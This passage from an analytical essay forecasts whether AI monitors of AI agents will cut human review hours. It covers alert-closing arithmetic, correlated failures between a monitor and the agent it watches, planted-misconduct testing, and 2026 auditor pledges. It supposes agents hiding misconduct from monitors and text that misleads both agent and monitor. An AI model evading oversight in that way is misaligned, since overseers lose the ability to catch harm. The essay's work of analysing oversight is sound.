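If software closes 90% of alerts, s is 0.1. The remaining alerts are likely to be the hardest, so t might be 2. Hours would then fall only if the number of alerts grew less than fivefold. Rechecking 2% of the closed alerts, at the old time per alert, would lower that limit to about 4.6 times. Nobody outside the companies can say with much confidence whether alerts will grow more than that in two years.

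Disagreements about the inputs compound. Multiplying 0.9, 0.55, 0.4 and 0.3 gives the whole forecast a probability of about 6%, while multiplying 0.99, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.7 gives about 53%. A reasonable person could defend either set. The procedure is more useful for finding where two forecasters disagree than for producing a precise number.

### Reasons to expect faster change than in past cases

One of several good arguments that AI is different is that AI companies are their own customers, whereas in most of the past cases somebody outside the company had to approve the change or might punish mistakes. This is a strong reason to raise the permission estimate, perhaps to 0.9 for routine actions. It is a weaker reason for alerts about serious misconduct, because missing one could harm outsiders and bring in regulators, insurers or courts.

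General models also avoid the narrowness that limited most radiology tools. One language model can read an agent's entire session and look for theft, sabotage and careless deletion at the same time. Radiology is therefore a poor guide to how much an AI monitor can cover, which supports a higher estimate of its performance in the field.

Another argument is that agents act too fast and too often for people to keep up, so the realistic alternative to an AI monitor is often no review. This argument is much weaker for serious alerts, which a filter can reduce to a handful a day. It also concerns what companies will permit, not how well the monitor works, since a company with no alternative may accept a poor monitor.

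AI might also speed up its own adoption. AI agents can do much of the upkeep that made SOAR playbooks disappointing, and could invent new attacks to test a monitor. The history of slow adoption might then mislead forecasters as badly as the history of mathematics misled the researchers who forecast 2054. Adoption has already run somewhat ahead of forecasts, so this possibility deserves some weight in the estimates for the field and for permission. So far, there is little sign that adoption has reduced total hours.

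These are all inside-view arguments, since they start from what is special about the new case. The curriculum team could no doubt have said what was special about its project. Such an argument should change the estimate for a particular stage, by an amount the forecaster is willing to state, but it is a poor reason to ignore the past cases altogether.

### Reasons to keep a discount

An AI company can own the whole system and still not know what its monitor has missed. A bank learns of missed fraud when cardholders complain, but nobody complains about misconduct that an agent has successfully hidden. Companies can plant fake misconduct and measure how much of it the monitor catches, which is much better than nothing. But even with a more capable model, the result applies only to the kinds of misconduct somebody thought to plant, and those are probably easier to catch than the rest.

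The monitor may also make the same mistakes as the agent it watches. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1%. But if the second check misses 60% of the actions that the first one misses, together they miss 6%. Two copies of one model may well fail together because they learned from the same data. A text that misleads the agent could also mislead the monitor. Claude Code's filter and its reasoning step use the same model. A company can reduce the danger by using a different model or a simpler kind of detector, but general models from different companies also learn from much of the same material.

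The breadth of general models makes this risk worse. A radiology tool that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding gets one kind of finding wrong, but a blind spot in a model that monitors everything could affect every kind of alert. That is a reason to hold down estimates of field performance even as test scores improve.

Demand for outside checks is also growing. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would each set up a safety monitoring team and hire an outside auditor before the end of the month (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies also promised minimum internal standards for controls by 31 January 2027, including controls meant to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor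 model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

The published commitments do not require people to read alerts, so they do not directly prevent companies from closing alerts automatically. If an outside auditor rechecked a random sample of closed alerts and found few mistakes, the company would have a better case for letting software close more alerts. But people would have to recheck the sample, collect evidence and answer the auditor's questions. Outside audits could therefore make it more likely that a company closes 90% of its alerts by machine, but less likely that people spend fewer hours on the work.
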